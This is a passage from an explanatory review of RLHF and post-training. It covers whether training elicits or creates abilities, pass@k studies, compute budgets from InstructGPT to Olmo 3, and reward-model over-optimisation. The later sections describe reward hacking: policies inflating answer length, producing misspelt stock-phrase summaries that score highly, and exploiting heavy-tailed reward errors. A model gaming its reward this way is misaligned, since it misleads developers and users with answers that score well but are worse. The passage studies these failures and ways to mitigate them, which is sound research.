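The first length minus the second is the amount of information the model contains about the task. A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would need to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. A program that can call a language model may need only a few lines of code and a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. "Small" has no natural definition, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the score against the length instead of choosing a cutoff.

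No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, but the length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper limit on the task's complexity. The researchers therefore wrote many programs and kept the shortest that reached the score. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples that the program unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before answering, and the rest contain a trained set of extra parameters. These three types correspond to the three kinds of evidence above. The model itself compresses the text, so prompts and examples that it already finds predictable add very little to the program's length.

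The team tested three openly documented models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, on GSM8K math problems, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation, about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

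These figures help to reconcile the two sides. Most of the improvement required only a few hundred bytes, but the last six percentage points required about 275 times as much information. Even the longest programs did not improve much on 78.4%. Raghavendra and colleagues were therefore right that high scores can require a lot of training data, but a useful level of performance can still be very close to what the base model already does.

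The researchers then compared models before and after post-training. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of 3 megabytes on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. The change was even larger for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, where the base model's score kept improving until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the whole model.

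This supports a form of the hypothesis, because pretraining supplied most of the information that the tasks required. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the best score the researchers obtained on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. But this does not make post-training trivial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program but not the work of finding it, and even a short program can be hard to find. The search could involve hundreds of thousands of examples. Post-training does this search once, in advance, so that a user can get the same performance with an ordinary request. It also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, although a better program might have achieved a higher score with the base model.

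The effect may be smaller on other tasks, because post-training for both model families included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which probably made the abilities they test unusually easy to bring out. The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show how much preference training contributed.

### Elicitation and creation

A short program shows that a model needs little extra information to do a task, but not whether it could already do the task some of the time. Li and Liu (2026) focus on this second question in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce with limited attempts and computing power. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creation if it expands the set. Their paper is an argument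 and contains no experiments.

From the formula for the ideal policy, Li and Liu work out when a rare answer, A, overtakes a common one, B:

r_A − r_B > β × ln(π₀(B)/π₀(A))

Suppose answer A starts out 1,000 times less likely than answer B. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, A's reward must be 6.9 higher than B's for the two to become equally likely. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a difference of 0.14 is enough. A small difference in reward can therefore turn an answer that users almost never saw into the usual one. Anyone who had drawn several thousand answers from the starting model would probably have found that answer, even though it looks like a new ability after training.

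Some behaviours are harder to reach because they depend on a long series of unlikely steps, as in a difficult proof or a task that requires many tool calls. Reweighting complete answers does not help if the model never completes one. Li and Liu argue that training must then change how the model generates attempts, for instance by searching through partial solutions, rewarding useful intermediate steps or letting the model learn from an environment. If the base model cannot produce a behaviour at all, the training must supply new information.

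The type of algorithm alone does not determine whether training adds an ability or brings out an existing one. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can add an ability, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to the reference model may only bring out one it already has.

The main difficulty with the distinction is that whether a solution counts as "accessible" depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. A solution that appears once in 5,000 attempts counts as new if the limit is 100 and as old if it is 50,000. Li and Liu accept this. A claim that training created an ability is therefore incomplete unless it gives the number of attempts allowed.

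### Does RLHF only elicit?

There is a good argument that RLHF brings out existing abilities rather than adding new ones. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy learns only from answers it generated, the reward provides no better answer to copy, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. In chat, a well-chosen prompt brought a large base model up to the level of its RLHF version, which fits this account.

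RLHF can do more than bring out existing abilities. It usually starts with demonstrations written by people, which can contain things the base model would rarely have produced. Repeated rounds of training can also add abilities. Once a rare answer has become common, the model can try variations on it that it was previously very unlikely to produce, and raters can reward the best of them.

Learning from preferences can create abilities in other settings. The simulated robot that learned to do a backflip in 2017 could not perform the movement at the start and had no pretrained model to draw on. It practised a great deal and had no reference model to stay close to. Language models normally explore much less and start with far more knowledge. The claim that RLHF only brings out existing abilities is therefore best understood as a description of how developers usually apply it, not as a limit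 on what human preferences can teach.

The claim is hard to test directly. A researcher would need to draw hundreds of answers from the base model and check whether any was as good as the tuned model's, and most chat requests have no automatic check. Such checks exist in mathematics and programming, so most of the careful tests examine training with verifiable rewards.

### What verifiable rewards have shown

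These tests use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. Training then raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 drops to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

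Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In all three, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models they had started from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

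Lucky guesses could explain some of this, because a model with enough attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved least often. Of 25 such problems for the base model, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably probable under the base model. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the learning model could solve.

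More recently, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which choices of token the training changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, a US competition for strong secondary-school students. They then built a hybrid that writes with the base model but takes the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ. About 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the trained model, yet it recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. The table shows the results of a larger run, as percentages of problems solved.

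| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's advantage disappears at 256 attempts, as in the earlier study. The hybrid's lead over the trained model at that point is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that training created new ways of reasoning.

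The experiment shows that "superficial" is a poor description of these changes. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut its accuracy by more than half. When the hybrid solved problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary content words. A few borrowed tokens also changed the rest of the answer, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Most tokens matched in the comparison of Llama 2 with its RLHF version, but two models can agree on 96% of tokens and still differ greatly in how often they are right.

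The training does more than make likely answers likelier. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that does this to the base model without training. It recovered 18–27% of the gain from training on an easier set of problems and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. The reward adds information about which of the model's answers are correct, because the model's own probabilities only imperfectly indicate this.

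In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary training with verifiable rewards tends to stay within the base model's range. GRPO, the algorithm they used, draws a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every reward is zero and so equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is most likely to happen on the hardest problems.

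Cai and colleagues found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them before continuing with reinforcement learning. They repeated this three times. Across five models, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average, while the new procedure raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. This counts as creation by Li and Liu's definition, at a budget of 256 attempts, and the new information came from the stronger model. Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve, so a stronger model may not always be necessary.

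None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the problems required a single written answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about much larger training runs in which models use tools and act over many steps, the conditions Li and Liu consider most favourable to creating new abilities. RLHF also differs from these experiments because a reward model usually scores some wrong answers higher than others. The policy can therefore learn even from a group of wrong answers, though it may learn to make them more appealing rather than correct.

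### Whether old behaviour is removed or bypassed

When post-training brings out one kind of behaviour, the behaviour it replaces may be gone or may just no longer be the default. Morris and colleagues kept the original weights frozen in their experiment, so deleting the 26 bytes of trained parameters restores the earlier model exactly. A large change in behaviour therefore does not require a model to lose anything. However, this experiment used verifiable rewards, and ordinary RLHF can overwrite any of the weights. Morris and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning makes small and relatively sparse changes to a model's weights and causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Small changes are less likely to erase the earlier behaviour entirely, but the model could still lose a particular skill.

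Some behaviour survives preference training. InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to, and asking a tuned model for several answers at once brings back much of the base model's variety. Other cases are less clear. Lin and colleagues found that a Mistral base model, given their prompt, correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version said the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to forgetting during supervised fine-tuning, but one wrong answer cannot show whether the fact was lost or only became harder to retrieve.

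Task complexity suggests a way to test whether training removed a behaviour or only bypassed it: look for the shortest program that restores it. The training bypassed the behaviour if a short prompt or a few hundred bytes of parameters can restore it, and removed it if restoring it takes about as much information as teaching it to a model that never had it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a related use of their measure, to estimate how much easier a published model makes a dangerous task. The same test would be useful for a model that has learned from raters to refuse such tasks, since an ability that training only bypassed could return with a different prompt or a little more fine-tuning.

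## Why preference training costs little computing power

RLHF used far less computing power than pretraining, which is part of the case that it brings out abilities the model already had. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. For InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is about 1.8% of the pretraining figure.

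That total slightly overstates the computing power used to produce the final model. The 4.9 petaflop/s-days were used to train a model with 16 passes through the contractors' demonstrations, but the policy in reinforcement learning started from a separate run with two passes.

A common estimate, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses, puts the operations needed for training at

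6 × parameters × tokens

For each token a model trains on, it performs about two operations per parameter to process the token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, its training took an estimated 3.15 × 10²³ operations. This is within 1% of OpenAI's published figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The same calculation for supervised fine-tuning, with 16 passes through 13,000 examples, gives 5.2 petaflop/s-days if every example fills the model's limit of 2,048 tokens, which is also close to the published figure.

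### Where the 60 petaflop/s-days went

The same arithmetic gives a rough breakdown of the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer. For every episode, it also trained the policy on eight passages of ordinary pretraining text. The table assumes each episode and each passage was 2,048 tokens long, the most the model could handle.

| Work | Tokens (billions) | Operations per token | Petaflop/s-days |
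|---|---|---|---|
| Policy generates answers | 0.52 | 2 × 175 billion | 2.1 |
| Reference model processes them | 0.52 | 2 × 175 billion | 2.1 |
| Reward model and value function | 0.52 | 10 × 6 billion | 0.4 |
| Policy learns from the rewards | 0.52 | 6 × 175 billion | 6.4 |
| Policy trains on pretraining text | 4.2 | 6 × 175 billion | 51 |
| Total | | | 62 |

OpenAI did not publish a breakdown, but the estimated total is close to its figure of 60 petaflop/s-days. More than four-fifths of that compute apparently went to training on pretraining text, which OpenAI had added to protect the model's scores on standard tests. Learning from the reward took at most about 11 petaflop/s-days, or 0.3% of the compute used for pretraining.

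This would explain why an outside estimate is so much lower than OpenAI's. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the preference stage at about 0.2% of pretraining compute, roughly what updating the policy from the reward would take on its own. It also estimates that training the reward model took 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, five orders of magnitude less than pretraining. That estimate counts one answer per prompt, but contractors ranked four to nine. Even with nine answers for every prompt, the reward model would have needed only about 0.25 petaflop/s-days.

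The pretraining text accounts for most of the operations but only doubled the training time. This is probably because the rest of the time goes largely to generating answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

### Why so few tokens were enough

Preference training takes little computing power because it uses few tokens. In the preference part of InstructGPT's training, each token took about 1.7 times as much compute as in pretraining, because the policy had to generate text before learning from it and a second large model was needed to check for drift. But there were about 570 times fewer tokens, so the total was about 0.3% of the compute used in pretraining (1.7/570).

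This explains how much computing power the training used, but not why half a billion tokens were enough for OpenAI to get a much better assistant. The likely reason is that GPT-3 could already do most of what customers wanted, and training only had to make it do so more reliably.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* supports this by estimating how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. All sizes of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size. Since raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the later training improved answers more than a 130-fold increase in pretraining compute did. A good prompt also improved GPT-3's answers more than a 130-fold increase in size did, without any training. If a few examples in a prompt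 can bring out much of the improvement, the model needs to learn little to make it permanent.

RLHF saved computing power only on the qualities that raters judged. InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3 on standard language tests, so a few weeks of RLHF could not have given a model the same knowledge as 130 times as much pretraining.

Developers also keep preference training short to limit the risk that the policy will exploit errors in the reward model.

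### Whether a small share limits what a model can learn

In 2022, OpenAI described its training procedure as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI reasoned that the procedure could teach the model little new compared with pretraining, because it used less than 2% as much compute and data. This conclusion is plausible, but the small share of compute does not prove it.

Two per cent of GPT-3's pretraining compute is still a large amount. With 60 petaflop/s-days, OpenAI could have pretrained a 2.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The 11 petaflop/s-days used for the preference part would have been enough to pretrain a model with about 500 million parameters on the same tokens, and that model would have learned grammar and many facts.

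Compute measures how much arithmetic training involves, not how much the model changes. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used most of its compute to prevent unwanted changes. By contrast, short fine-tuning runs have taught models recent news, and training on 20 worked solutions from a stronger model was enough to start extending the range of problems a model could solve.

The raters supplied very little information, which is a better argument for OpenAI's conclusion. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits. If the raters had ranked nine answers to each of the 33,000 prompts, their rankings would have contained at most 76 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a model French or programming, but plenty to change which of its existing behaviours it uses.

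This limit does not apply to the 13,000 demonstrations, which contained whole answers. It also does not rule out learning through practice, which is how the simulated robot learned its backflip. InstructGPT practised much less, because it wrote only about eight answers to each prompt.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that scaling up reinforcement learning lets models perform tasks they could not do before, no matter how much computing power was used to run them. It also cautions that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales. A large training budget would not prove that a model had gained new abilities, since training can use a great deal of compute to make a model more consistent.

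### What the ratio leaves out

The 1.8% covers two successful training runs. OpenAI tried five learning rates (settings for how far each update moves the parameters) when fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations. If all five runs finished, they took about 25 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for one run. Ouyang and colleagues say the total cost of collecting data and running experiments was still a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3, but they do not give the fraction.

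The ratio also omits the work of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. Newer forms of reinforcement learning require developers to choose tasks and design rewards, and The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* points out that compute estimates usually exclude this labour.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, sorts the full costs into three "alignment taxes" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the model before this training. Leike proposes measuring it by the extra computing needed at the time of use to make up the loss. If a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks, the tax is 30%, because each of those tasks needs three extra answers. (Leike's post gives 40%,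 which counts all four.)

A development tax covers the effort and expense of the training, including software, raters, compute and researchers' time. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT's total development cost was about 5–20% of GPT-3's. That is roughly 3 to 11 times the share of compute, which suggests that most of the cost of early preference training lay outside the final runs. Leike expected this cost to depend little on the model's size, since raters and software cost about the same for large and small models. The same effort therefore becomes a smaller share of the total as pretraining budgets grow.

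The third is a time-to-deployment tax, the delay between having a pretrained model and having one ready for customers. Developers must collect demonstrations, fine-tune, collect comparisons, train a reward model, run reinforcement learning and evaluate the result, mostly in sequence, and each step may take several attempts. The process took about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI later cut it to about three by reusing data and code, but Leike warned that models doing work people struggle to evaluate would need new methods, which could lengthen the process again.

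Developers have a strong commercial incentive to keep all three taxes low. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be too high in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. Most customers preferred InstructGPT to a base model of similar size, though, so for them its performance tax was negative.

Experiments still account for most of the compute used in AI development generally. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These figures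 combine pretraining and post-training, so they do not show how much experimentation preference training needs.

### How reinforcement learning became expensive

Post-training as a whole now sometimes takes substantial computing power. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, put pretraining at 2.664 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and all post-training at 5,000, or about 0.2% as much. These figures exclude the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training computing budget of more than 10% of that used for pretraining.

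Much of this growth comes from training on tasks with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with large-scale reinforcement learning in six areas, including mathematics, programming and searching for information with software tools. It used their answers to train the final model, which then went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. This last stage combined reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training. Reasoning and agent tasks had rule-based rewards, while for general requests a reward model scored answers against a rubric written for each prompt. DeepSeek does not report separately how much computing power the alignment training used.

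Estimates for other reasoning models show a similar rise from a low starting point. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining one model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the increase in reasoning training from OpenAI's o1 to o3 at tenfold. Epoch AI calculated that if such jumps continued every few months, within perhaps a year this training could use as much compute as the largest training runs. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the growth rate of total training compute at the time.

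*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) describes laboratories as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. It also says that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at the leading laboratories, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

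Verifiable rewards contribute to this growth partly because the answers are long. If a training run samples 16 answers of 10,000 tokens each for one mathematics problem, the model generates 160,000 tokens for that problem, whereas InstructGPT generated at most about 1,000 in an episode. An automatic check can also grade millions of attempts without new human ratings.

Not every recent model has followed this pattern. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose developers started from an existing model and continued its pretraining. The final reinforcement learning run took 763 of about 53,000 recorded GPU-hours, or 1.4%, while supervised fine-tuning took 32%. The total excludes discarded runs and the original model's pretraining.

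Research has not settled how far compute should shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models with 20 to 680 million parameters and found that reinforcement learning depends heavily on a good starting model. Small budgets were best spent mostly on pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) modelled the whole training process mathematically and also found that this share rises at first, but then falls at still larger budgets. In its model, pretraining received the largest share when the budget covered all three stages.

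### The cost of preference training today

No leading laboratory publishes the compute it uses for preference training alone. The closest public figures come from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that releases its models' full training records. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training a 32-billion-parameter model separately. Based on its figures, pretraining took about 43,000 GPU-days. The preference stage used DPO, and a search for the best learning rate took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each rate tried. Each run therefore used about 48 GPU-days, or 0.1% of the pretraining compute. If the team tried four rates, as it did for supervised fine-tuning, the whole search used about 0.4%.

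Reinforcement learning, mainly with verifiable rewards, used far more computing power than DPO. After an initial run of about five days, the team trained for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension alone took about 4,700 GPU-days, which is 11% of the computing power used for pretraining and nearly 100 times that of a single DPO run.

These figures suggest that preference training can take very little compute even when post-training as a whole does not. But DPO generates no answers during training, so a laboratory using PPO with a reward model would need more compute for the same number of examples. Reinforcement learning also uses the hardware less efficiently, so it looks larger when measured in GPU-days than in operations. GPU-days don't measure elapsed time, either. Post-training took about nine of the project's 56 days, partly because the team had to repeat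 runs, evaluate the results and recover from crashes.

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, argues that papers should report how they divide compute between generating answers, updating the model and scoring the answers, as well as the total. In InstructGPT's preference training, scoring took less than 1% of the compute, because a small reward model read each answer once. That share could be much higher where a large model reasons about each answer before grading it. To isolate preference training, a laboratory would also have to report which prompts used raters' preferences and which used automatic checks. DeepSeek does not report this split for its combined stage.

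## When the reward model is optimised too far

Past a certain point, further preference training keeps raising the reward model's score but makes raters like the answers less. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a particular flaw in the reward model. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

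### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the reward model's score for an answer is the quality raters would see in it plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring answer favours good answers, but it also favours answers whose error happens to be large and positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero:

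expected quality = score × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

V_q and V_e are the variances of quality and error. If V_e is a quarter of V_q, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4.

In this case a higher score still means a better answer on average, but the improvement is smaller than the score indicates. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as answers become more unusual. This is likely, because developers fit the reward model to a limited number of comparisons between fairly ordinary answers. If raters usually preferred the longer answer, the model may score every longer answer higher, and the data has no comparisons to correct this for answers far longer than any the raters saw.

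Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far reward models trained on the same comparisons agree about unfamiliar answers. They trained 25 reward models of each size, changing only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose differently more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further on summaries from a language model trained by reinforcement learning against one of them.

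### From better summaries to worse ones

Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation with human raters. They trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early version of their reward model, and raters compared the policies' summaries with those written by the Reddit posters. As the penalty weakened, raters' preference for the policies' summaries first rose and then fell, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

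The summaries from one heavily optimised policy, about 250 nats from the reference model, were long, misspelt and strangely alike. One got the gist of a post about a broken fridge roughly right, but it began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended "pls halp", after several stock phrases that also appeared in summaries of unrelated posts.

### Measuring the curve

Tracing this rise and fall precisely would take many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a model. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and called it the "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter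 policy against each one and tracked the gold score.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how fast errors reduce it. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

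For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). Take a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for illustration:

| d | KL (nats) | Answers drawn per prompt | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Drawing 22,000 answers would give no better quality than drawing six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The last row of the table is outside the range they tested.

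For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at ln d = a/b − 1, where it equals b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at 7.4 nats. Larger reward models had a lower b but almost the same a. If b falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 at 20 nats, so a better reward model allows more optimisation and a larger gain.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance, whatever their size. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

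One riddle in the study is about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at almost four times the sponge's score, but the gold model scored the tornado much lower than the sponge. Out of 30,000, the reward model scored an answer about a pothole highest, and the gold model scored that answer slightly above the sponge. The experiment uses the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality, even though the gold model also makes mistakes.

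### Length as an exploited feature

Answer length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from longer answers. On WebGPT, a set of human-rated answers to open-ended questions, training increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

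Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. AI judges standing in for people preferred the result to the fine-tuned model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Any bias the judges may have towards length doesn't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model produced even longer text but won only 48% of comparisons. They suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

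The problem persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward that accounted for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra text was unnecessary.

Removing all influence of length would be a mistake, because longer answers often contain more information. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can redirect the policy towards others, and reward models have many. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to score apologies highly, and *One Bias After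 Another* (2026) found that leading reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. A simple correction cannot remove that preference because it is too entangled with content.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not correct the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty only made training converge sooner, which had much the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

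The KL penalty, which makes training settle sooner, can still be valuable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary once the reward model was trained to give deliberately low scores to answers it might be overrating.

Developers cannot find the peak using the penalty or early stopping alone. The reward model's score keeps rising past it, so they need a separate check, such as new human ratings.

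*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that chance is 1/t². A policy could copy the reference model 99% of the time and give an answer with an error above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead gave an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, the reward would rise just as much and the divergence would be below 0.0002 nats. The penalty would be close to zero, yet users would see no improvement, because almost every answer would be the same as before.

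With light-tailed errors, this trick takes the policy far from the reference model. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the policy with errors above 1,000 would be about 10 nats away. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. But they think errors are not independent of quality in practice, and length is one obvious reason.

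They also tested two openly available reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. A search for token sequences that one of the models overrated found only extremely improbable text. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference model, and its average reward would rise by about 0.02. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore looks unlikely for those models. Developers can rule it out by capping the reward, but ordinary over-optimisation can still happen without heavy tails.

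Later work has looked for better constraints than the KL penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), an attack on the reward model produced heavy-tailed rewards. True quality rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but was steadier under a penalty based on a different divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards regions where the reward model tends to be more accurate, which outperformed the KL penalty in its tests.

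### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

Another way to limit over-optimisation is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three methods, which use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. If four models score an answer 1 and a fifth mistakenly scores it 6, the average is 2, so the policy still gets extra reward from the fifth model's error. Using the lowest score, 1, removes that extra reward.

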